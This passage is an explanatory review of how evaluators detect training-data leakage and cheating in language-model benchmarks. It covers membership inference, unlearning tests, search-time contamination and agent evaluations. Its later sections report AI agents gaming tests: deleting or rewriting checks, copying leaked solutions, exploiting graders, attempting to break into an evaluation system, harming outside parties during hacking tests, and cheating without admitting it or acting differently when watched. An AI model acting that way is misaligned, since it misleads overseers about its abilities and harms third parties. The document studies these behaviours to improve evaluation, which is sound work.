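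However, models that have never had some knowledge can also acquire it with little compute. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, and left out proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they performed as well as unfiltered ones.

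For the largest model, this cost between \$47 and \$79 of computing time. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is less than half a per cent of the computation used in its pretraining. These models had no earlier knowledge to recover, and neither did Marosi and Antal's chess models. An evaluator who saw an unlearned model recover with so little computation might still conclude that the unlearning had failed, so a relearning test needs a clean reference model of the same general ability.

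The compute needed for recovery also rises steeply with model size. The protein model with 150 million parameters needed 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), and the one with 3 billion needed 14 to 24. An evaluator therefore can't judge a large suspect model by the compute a small clean one needs to relearn.

Matching a filtered model may also not be enough for a developer who wants to prevent misuse. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. Matching such a model shows that the weights no longer store the knowledge, but a user with a search tool could still supply it.

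### Exposing the data by comparing two models

Retraining can create a privacy problem if the original model is still available. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack on exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains without the forget set. The attacker needs the next-token probabilities from both the old and new models. Differences between them point to what the developer removed. The attack uses the old model to guide the new one, and it extracted more of the removed text than earlier methods did, in some cases twice as much.

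The retrained model scores perfectly on privacy leakage because that measure compares it with itself. It would pass a relearning test for the same reason. These tests measure what a single model reveals, but an attacker gains an advantage by having both the original and the retrained model. An online service can withdraw the original, but a developer who has published the weights can't take back downloaded copies. In that case, releasing a retrained version may draw attention to the data that someone asked to have deleted.

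## Measuring memorization against models that never saw the example

Researchers can also measure how much models memorized a single example by comparing models trained with and without it. Suppose 90% of the models trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, but only 20% of the models trained without it do. The photograph's memorization score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The 0.2 is the honest baseline for that photograph, and the 0.7 is the excess. Because the researchers chose the training data, they know which models had seen the answer, and the excess measures how much seeing it helped.

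Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write the score for example $i$ in a training set $S$ as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow S}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\leftarrow S\setminus i}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the image, $y_i$ is its label, and $h$ is a model trained either on all of $S$ or on $S$ without that example. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights.

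### Scoring every example at once

Scoring each example separately would take too many models. An estimate with a standard error of 0.1 needs roughly 100 models per example, or 5 million for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so they could use the same models to score every image. For each image, about 1,400 of their 2,000 ImageNet models had it in their training data and 600 did not, which gives a standard error of about 0.02.

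The result differs a little from the definition because each model trained on only part of the data. An unusual photograph has fewer similar ones to help the models that never saw it, so its score may be somewhat too high.

About 32% of the ImageNet photographs scored 0.3 or more. They were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled images. Removing them from training lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The models had therefore learned something useful from the examples they memorized. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training image clearly raised accuracy on one test image. A leaked test question might likewise help a model answer a similar question that did not leak. An evaluator who used the similar question as a control item would then underestimate the leak.

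Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, training a network once on all the data and then retraining only its final layer on each random subset. This version failed completely to detect memorized examples. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so no reference model was truly trained without a given image, and the excess over the reference disappeared.

### Counterfactual memorization in text

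Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Counterfactual memorization is the share of a document's tokens that models predict correctly after training on the document, minus the share they predict correctly without training on it. For each of three collections (news, web pages and Wikipedia articles), they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, a 2026 paper, uses the same definition of counterfactual memorization.

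In the news collection, an old press notice typed in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two nearly identical notices about stock options scored only 0.04 each. The collection contained many such notices, so a model could predict one well after training on the others.

A low score therefore doesn't mean a model can't recite the text. If 50 websites have copied a test question, removing one copy from the training data will hardly change the model's answer. To measure the leak, a researcher has to remove all 50 together. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models that trained on them couldn't learn them.

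Averaged over all documents, the score should be close to the gap between accuracy on training text and accuracy on new text. For news, these accuracies were 47.6% and 31.1%, a gap of 0.165. Each model trained on its data 60 times, far more than is usual for a large language model, so the scores are probably higher than they would be in practice.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Membership inference starts from a finished model and asks whether its training data included a particular example. The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced, uses the same kind of reference models:

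1. Train many reference models on random halves of a pool of data, so that about half of the models have trained on any given example.
2. Record the probability $p$ that each reference model gives to the example's correct answer, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The converted values roughly follow a normal curve.
3. Fit one curve to the models that trained on the example and another to those that did not.
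4. Take the same measurement $z$ from the suspect model, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The attack's output is the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(z;\ \mu_{\text{in}},\ \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(z;\ \mu_{\text{out}},\ \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose the models that trained on the example average 2.2 on the converted scale, a probability of 0.9. The others average −1.4, a probability of 0.2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the suspect model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, $z$ is 1.4 and the ratio is about 35, which means the measurement is about 35 times as likely if the model trained on the example as if it did not.

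A version that takes less compute uses only models that never trained on the example. It estimates how often such a model would be at least as confident as the suspect model. Here, the suspect model's confidence is 2.8 standard deviations above their average, a level such a model would reach about 3 times in 1,000.

Each example needs its own curves because some examples are easy for any model. An older attack labels an example as training data if the model predicts it well. Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a model that classified small photographs, and the attack was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images that the model predicted best, the attack was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

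Average accuracy hides such failures, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how many training examples an attack identifies when it mislabels only a small share of non-training examples as training data. When that error rate was set at 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of the training images and the older attack identified almost none. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.4%.

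### Strong attacks on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the attack on models trained on far more text than those in earlier studies. They trained more than 4,000 models on web pages and used 128 reference models for each attack. Doubling the reference models to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%.

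They measured success by AUC, as researchers do for privacy leakage in unlearning, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The models in this comparison had gone through their training data once:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack worked, but not well, and repeating the training data made it stronger. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, with the same total amount of training. Against a model with 140 million parameters, it reached 0.797 after ten passes.

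Of the 1,000 texts the attack ranked most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. None of these was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing it. A test that checks whether a model reproduces its training data would have missed all of them.

Even with 128 reference models, an evaluator often couldn't tell whether a model had been trained once on a particular page. For many texts, the chance of a correct identification was close to 50% and varied widely with the order of the training data. A whole benchmark is easier to judge, because weak evidence from hundreds of questions adds up.

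### Predictors that never query the model

Attacks that use no reference models should not beat one that uses 128, but Hayes and colleagues point out that several papers had reported higher AUCs, of about 0.8, for attacks that use none. The attacks targeted different models, so the comparison is loose, but the higher scores suggest that something was wrong with the tests.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, had already found a likely cause. To test an attack, researchers need "members", which were in the model's training data, and "non-members", which were not. Because few developers set aside a random sample of their training data, researchers often used newer texts as non-members. Das and colleagues built blind baselines that read the texts but never queried the model, and compared them with the best published attack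 on eight datasets:

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all months against one | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
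| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events after 2022. Checking the dates mentioned in each page was enough to find 52.3% of the members. A simple classifier based on which words appear found 94.7%. For the first arXiv comparison, Das and colleagues guessed that a scientific paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

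Removing the difference in dates didn't always help. The Gutenberg dataset included only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg, an online library, had changed the format of its introductory notes, and links ending in ".htm" rather than ".html" helped to identify the members. In LAION-MI, a set of image captions, a program had translated the non-members into English. Some of the members contained Russian letters or unusual spaces that the program rarely or never produced.

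On three of the datasets, the blind baseline leads by less than a point, which could be chance. Even a tie would not be evidence that the attacks work, because an attack that extracts information from the model should clearly beat a predictor that ignores the model. The attacks may still learn something from the model, but we can't tell from these datasets.

Das and colleagues recommend using models trained on a random sample of a larger pool, and passing the non-members through the same quality filters. DataComp, for images with captions, and DataComp-LM, for text, are two such pools. The Pile, an open collection of training text, has an official test set that serves the same purpose. Hayes and colleagues trained on random halves of their data, and Hubble's developers assigned passages to training at random. With such a split, a blind baseline should score no better than chance. Hayes and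 colleagues report that many published attacks then barely do better than chance.

### Two recent detectors

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, which tests whole datasets for contamination. CoDeC measures the probability a model assigns to a text, then measures it again with another text from the same dataset placed before it. The added text usually raises the probability if the model hasn't seen the dataset, but can lower it if the model has memorized the dataset. The CoDeC score is the share of texts that become less probable. Across 13 models with known training data, it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%.

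For models trained on the Pile, the seen datasets were parts of the Pile, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. The unseen ones were newer and included school mathematics problems, recent news, product reviews and a computer's log file. A blind baseline could tell many of these datasets apart by dates and type of text, and would probably score well above 50%. It might not reach 99.9%, because the unseen datasets also include old books and the seen ones also include mathematics problems.

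Zawalski and colleagues compare CoDeC with three methods that all query the model, so none is a blind baseline. The closest thing to one is a check of how varied each dataset's texts are. Variety was related to the CoDeC score, but too weakly to explain it.

Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that CoDeC responds to training. They trained four models further on datasets that included five the models hadn't seen, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time. A blind baseline would give the same result before and after the training, since the texts hadn't changed.

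It can also give false alarms. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning interferes with ordinary text prediction. Training on some MMLU questions also raised the score for others that the model had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, including one known to be clean.

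In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the problem in their detector for programming benchmarks. They split each of eight benchmarks at random into four parts. They fine-tune the model under attack on one part and use another as the non-members. They do the same with a different model and the remaining two parts, then train the detector on that model's answers. The detector's inputs include how closely the generated code matches the official solution and whether it passes the tests.

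Because the split is random, a blind baseline should average an AUC of 0.5. The paper's comparison of eight methods doesn't include one, but that matters less here than for CoDeC. It could still matter on the smallest benchmarks, which have 70 tasks. With 17 or 18 tasks in each part, a blind baseline's AUC would have a standard error of about 0.1 on any one split. The detector's average lead over the next-best method was 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the model. The simulated leak is also easier to detect than most real ones, because the models trained on the leaked tasks 20 times.

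Zhao and colleagues also tried the detector on a real leak. It identified more than 65% of 108 problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, that were known to be in the training data of StarCoder-7B. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of clean problems the detector flags, since flagging two-thirds of all problems at random would find about as many. The random split doesn't protect this test either, because the leaked problems may be more popular or easier than the rest, and a blind baseline might identify them from those differences.

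### Why an outsider can't bound false accusations

A publisher that accuses a company of training on its articles has to show that its test would rarely accuse an innocent company. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an outsider can't show this for a large commercial model. The false-positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x)\in R\big]$$

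where $x$ is the disputed article and $D_0$ is the company's training data without it. $T$ is the result of the test, such as the model's loss on the article, and $R$ is the range of results that the publisher treats as proof. To estimate this rate, the publisher would have to train several clean twins, which an outsider can rarely do.

Testing the same model on other articles is not a substitute for testing the twins. Suppose that, because of random variation in training, half of all clean models would have a loss of 0 on the disputed article and half a loss of 1, while all of them would have a loss of 1 on every other unseen article. A publisher that treats any loss below 0.5 as proof of training would find no false alarms among the other articles, but it would wrongly accuse half of the companies that never trained on the disputed one.

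Newer articles also differ from older ones in date and subject, as the blind baselines showed. Comparing articles from just before and just after the model's knowledge cutoff reduces that difference but covers only a narrow period. The company may also have collected the publisher's articles long before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested articles were in the training data.

A publisher could not fairly compare the published article with unpublished drafts instead, because publication changes what other people write on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and was as likely to choose "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the books would still give the real name a far higher probability, because it had trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. A fair comparison would need a model trained on a web in which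 everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

This objection has less force against someone checking a benchmark than against someone making a copyright claim, which depends on the source of the text. If a model learned the answers from an online discussion of the test, its score is inflated whether or not it trained on the original file.

The argument is about what outsiders can prove. The company could train the twins itself, as Hayes and colleagues did for small models. Their results suggest that even a publisher who overcame the problem would often have only weak evidence about an article that appeared once in the model's training data.

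### Planting random strings

An outsider can avoid the need for a clean twin by planning ahead. Before publishing an article, the publisher draws a string at random from a large set of possible strings and hides it in the page's code. A nine-digit number would do. Later, the publisher measures the model's loss on the real string and on the others that it might have drawn, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the real string is among the lowest $k$, the publisher concludes that the model trained on it. The chance of a false accusation is then

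$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible strings. Whatever a clean model's quirks, at most $k$ strings can be among its lowest $k$. The publisher drew the real string without regard to the model, so the chance of having drawn one of those is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With 1,000 possible strings and $k=10$, that is 1%. The strings that the publisher did not draw serve as the honest baseline.

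The draw must be truly random, and the string must be meaningless so that nobody writes about it. The method limits false accusations but may miss cases where a company did train on the page. The company might strip hidden text from web pages, or the model might not memorize a string that appeared only once in its training data.

If a model memorizes each planted string only weakly, a publisher can compensate by planting a different string in each of many articles. For a model that never saw the articles, the real strings would rank on average at the 50th percentile. With 100 articles, the standard error of that average is 2.9 points. An average at the 42nd percentile or lower would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000, so the average can be evidence of memorization even if no single string stands out.

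Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, in which a random key slightly biases the published text toward certain words, and a model trained on enough of that text picks up the same bias. The other is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, provided the prompt doesn't reveal it.

Benchmark makers could adapt the idea by writing two equally good versions of each question, publishing one chosen by coin flip, and keeping the other private. A model that wasn't trained on the published questions should assign a higher probability to the published version about half the time. A model that did so on 550 of 1,000 questions would be more than three standard errors above that baseline.

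## Agents that find the answer during the test

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. These tools allow another kind of leakage, because the agent may find the answer while taking the test. This can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model, since the model's weights don't need to contain anything about the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, seems to have recalled hidden test rules from its training.

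The evaluator builds the honest baseline by running the same agent on the same tasks in an environment that doesn't contain the solutions. This takes little effort because it requires no retraining. Both runs use the same model, so a difference in model ability can't explain a score above the baseline.

### Answers found by searching

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from the company Perplexity. They used GPQA, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For each question, they checked whether the agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets:

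| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.4% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The makers of HLE and GPQA restrict access to the official files, but other users had posted open copies.

On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on questions it had found copies of than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Even a drop of 15 percentage points would change the overall HLE score by only about half a point, because few questions were involved.

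When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the GPQA questions for which the agents had found copies. Comparing different questions had hidden this effect, because with Hugging Face available the agents did no better on these questions than on the others.

Blocking one website leaves copies elsewhere, so Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, which can't contain copies of it. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of useful newer pages, and some leaks may have remained because Perplexity's date filter can fail to exclude pages with no recorded date. Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on HLE with search as without it, but much of that gain could come from legitimate research, so a run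 with no search would be the wrong baseline.

### Exposure and inflation

An agent can find many answers online without scoring much higher. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini Deep Research on 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam. For 60 of them, the agent visited pages containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so all its searching added only 2 points.

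Most of their experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect, on six medical benchmarks. The agent found a page with the question and answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark, and for 1% to 8% of those in the other five. On MedMCQA, it got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its total score.

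Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where its searches returned no sites associated with benchmarks (20.8%). However, the agent found the complete answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may come from differences in question difficulty, since accuracy across the six benchmarks wasn't consistently higher when the agent found a benchmark site.

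Rerunning the affected questions with the leaked pages blocked avoids this problem. Anthropic reports doing this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, after finding that a team of agents had reached 11 answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of web research. In the rerun, the agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and the total score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points.

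### Solutions left in the test environment

Blocking the internet doesn't stop an agent from finding a solution that is already on the computer it is using. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that some agents in its own tests had discovered the solution to a task in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Someone had accidentally included the solution in a configuration file. Software tasks can have the same flaw if the project's change history includes the later fix.

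In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported the results of a search through CAISI's past test records. An AI reviewer flagged suspicious runs, and people then checked the cases of successful cheating:

| Benchmark | How the agent got the pass | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found solutions or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
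| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks from the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the target without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These percentages are lower bounds, since the reviewer may have missed some cases. The average also doesn't show differences between models. On Cybench, CAISI found that only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had succeeded by looking up solutions.

Only the first two rows involve leaked information. In the other two, the agent exploited a weakness in the scoring, which CAISI calls grader gaming. Grader gaming also inflates the score, but removing the solutions from the environment wouldn't prevent it, so the evaluator has to repair the scoring as well.

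CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing leftover files and change histories, preventing agents from editing anything used in scoring, and adding checks hidden from the agent. It also recommends stating the rules clearly in the prompt and failing any run that breaks them. To find such runs, evaluators should review the transcripts, which record each step the agent took. CAISI's AI reviewers became more reliable when they received the intended solution and could flag passing runs that reached the result another way.

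Evaluators should also publish their internet settings. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. That difference alone could have made CAISI's scores higher than theirs.

### Control tasks for a sealed environment

Blocking an agent's internet access also blocks legitimate uses. In CAISI's records, agents mostly used the internet to install software and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but lets agents install software and visit approved websites during hacking tests.

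The evaluator can add control tasks, whose solutions are not available anywhere, to measure how much legitimate help the agent loses in a sealed environment. Suppose an agent solves 70% of the benchmark tasks with open internet access and 58% in the sealed environment. On control tasks of similar difficulty, it solves 66% and 60%. The 6-point drop on the control tasks probably comes from losing documentation and other ordinary help. Subtracting it from the benchmark drop gives a corrected excess of (70 − 58) − (66 − 60), or 6 points.

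Safety is another reason to restrict access. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents taking one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

### Faster than the hardware allows

When a task is to make a program faster, the honest baseline can be a physical limit, because the evaluator can calculate the shortest time in which a chip could do a given amount of work. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use such limits in a benchmark that asks agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The limit is

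$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the minimum runtime. In one task, a kernel must move about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum. If an agent reports 0.03 milliseconds, either the kernel didn't do the required work within the measured time or the evaluator got the minimum wrong.

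Lin and colleagues check both possibilities. Their calculation uses the input's size but not its values, so an honest kernel might need less work than the formula assumes if, for example, many of the values are repeated.

Many submissions that cheat stay within the limit. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) after automated checks of the code and its behaviour. The most common problem, in 6.4% of submissions, was calculating with less precision than the task required. A kernel that does this can beat an honest competitor and still be slower than the limit. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that reported implausibly large speedups from kernels that reused saved results but still passed the correctness checks.

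### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Evaluators can also limit honest scores by making a task impossible. The honest pass rate is then zero, much as wrong answer keys cap honest scores in a question-and-answer test. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made programming tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench impossible. In one version, they changed a test to require a result that contradicted the task description. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description and report any conflict, so a pass meant an agent had broken the instructions.

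GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed test. To check that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues ran the original fix and the unmodified code on each one, and removed any task that either version passed.

That check doesn't exclude every honest pass. Where a SWE-bench description is vague, as in some of the tasks OpenAI audited, a reasonable solution that differs from the original fix might still pass a changed test. No honest solution can pass two contradictory tests, so the 54% is stronger evidence than the 76%.

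Neither figure measures how much cheating raised GPT-5's score on the ordinary benchmark, where it could solve many tasks honestly. Cheating rates depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

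Zhong and colleagues also ran the original, solvable tasks as controls. Hiding the tests from the agents almost eliminated cheating on the impossible tasks, but the agents then solved fewer of the solvable ones. Letting the agents read the tests but not change them restored their honest performance, though it still allowed some forms of cheating.

AISI once created an impossible task by accident when it set up a hacking test incorrectly. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model tried to break into the evaluation system from an outside service, which set off a security alert. Models also try to cheat on tasks they can solve. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, across five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's hacking tests, the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude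 Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Many of these attempts may have failed, so the rates don't measure how much cheating raised the scores.

### Counting the runs that cheated

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that leading models often exploited flaws in its tests. CAISI's *Background* quotes METR's examples, such as changing the scoring code and gaining access to reference answers. The rate of cheating varied greatly by task. In one RE-Bench task, an agent must speed up a training program while still producing nearly the same trained model. METR found cheating in almost 100% of runs on this task, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. Abnormally high scores were one of the signs METR used to detect the cheating.

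In June 2026, METR found that cheating could almost entirely determine a result. It was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
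| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates reliable. The lowest is accurate only if the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, but Claude answered eight of the 11 BrowseComp questions correctly once the leaked pages were gone. Leaving out the cheating runs avoids that assumption but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Fixing the flaws and rerunning those tasks would give a better estimate, although the model might then find other flaws.

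### Better than the human reference

Evaluators often compare an agent's result with a human expert's solution. A better result deserves a closer look, but it may reflect real skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI systems were rapidly surpassing expert baselines. The expert's solution shows only what one person achieved, usually in limited time, whereas no honest run can beat a correctly calculated physical limit.

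People can mistake a difficult problem for a physical limit. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that Anthropic used to hire engineers, in which candidates had to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the program, then stopped because it concluded that the chip's memory could not deliver data any faster. Most people who take the test conclude the same. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the problem, and after two hours it matched the best human score for that amount of time. An evaluator who had accepted the apparent memory limit would have wrongly suspected leakage.

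Anthropic later released the test to the public. Claude's best result at that point was 1,363 cycles, and the best human solution was substantially better. Anthropic's release notes warn that every first-day submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. The score alone could not have shown this, because a valid solution could also take fewer than 1,300 cycles.

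An evaluator who sees a result better than the human reference should therefore rerun the submitted program with the original tests in a fresh environment, and read the transcript to see how the agent reached it. The agent's actions are better evidence than its explanations. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

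## Building the check into a safety evaluation

Leakage can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the safety test measures. On a test of dangerous skills, it usually overstates the danger. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a hacking test. A model that would score 52% without leakage gains 10 points from solutions in its training data, and the developer adds safeguards it doesn't need. The inflated score can also hide a later increase in danger. If the next model scores 62% without leakage, it will seem no more capable than its predecessor, although its real skill has risen by 10 points.

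Exposure to a test can also lower the score. A model that recognises a published set of hazardous questions may refuse to answer them, even though it would answer similar questions from a user. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns that models may behave differently when the prompt suggests a test, and may do so without mentioning it.

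Leakage in a test of honesty, refusal or other good conduct makes a model look safer than it is. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that a model trained directly on such a test might learn to behave well only in the test's scenarios. Developers can cause the same problem without training on the test, by repeatedly adjusting the training until the score improves. Anthropic's safety case depends on avoiding this, and one step in the argument of its February 2026 risk report is headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

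Leakage can hide hazardous knowledge that a developer claims to have removed from a model. A developer who has the test questions can train the model to fail only those questions while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. In this case, the suspicious result is a score lower than that of a model never trained on the subject.

### Before the run

The evaluator should first write down which reference applies and what result would be too good. The choice depends on the claim:

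| Claim under test | Cheapest adequate reference | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous skill | The same model on new private tasks of equal difficulty | A higher score on the published tasks |
| The model behaves well | The same model in newly written scenarios | Better conduct in the published scenarios |
| Unlearning removed the knowledge | Small models trained without it | More knowledge than the reference after relearning, or implausibly little before |

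A perfectly honest model could score 100% on a test of honesty, so no score is too high in itself. If a model tells the truth in 98% of published scenarios but only 85% of new ones, the gap is the reason for concern.

People who hope to release a model will tend to question an alarming score and accept a reassuring one. Writing the rules first, known as preregistration, limits this. The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators review and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they begin work on the model. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) notes that preregistration is easier for an evaluation than for designing a model, which is less predictable.

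The next step is to reserve test items for the final score. The Network suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It describes adjusting settings on the final items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. With 300 questions, this split leaves only 60 to 90 for the final score. At 75 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is almost 6 points, which is too large to detect most leaks. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator looking for leakage should usually reserve a larger share.

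Some of the reserved questions should be control items, produced in the same way as the target items, because small differences in production can spoil a comparison. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the competition website Kaggle. In one competition, the organisers inserted artificial alien signals into real radio recordings and carefully matched their averages. But their program stored the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision, and the resulting tiny differences were enough to identify them. An evaluator who compares published scenarios with new ones can check for such differences by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart.

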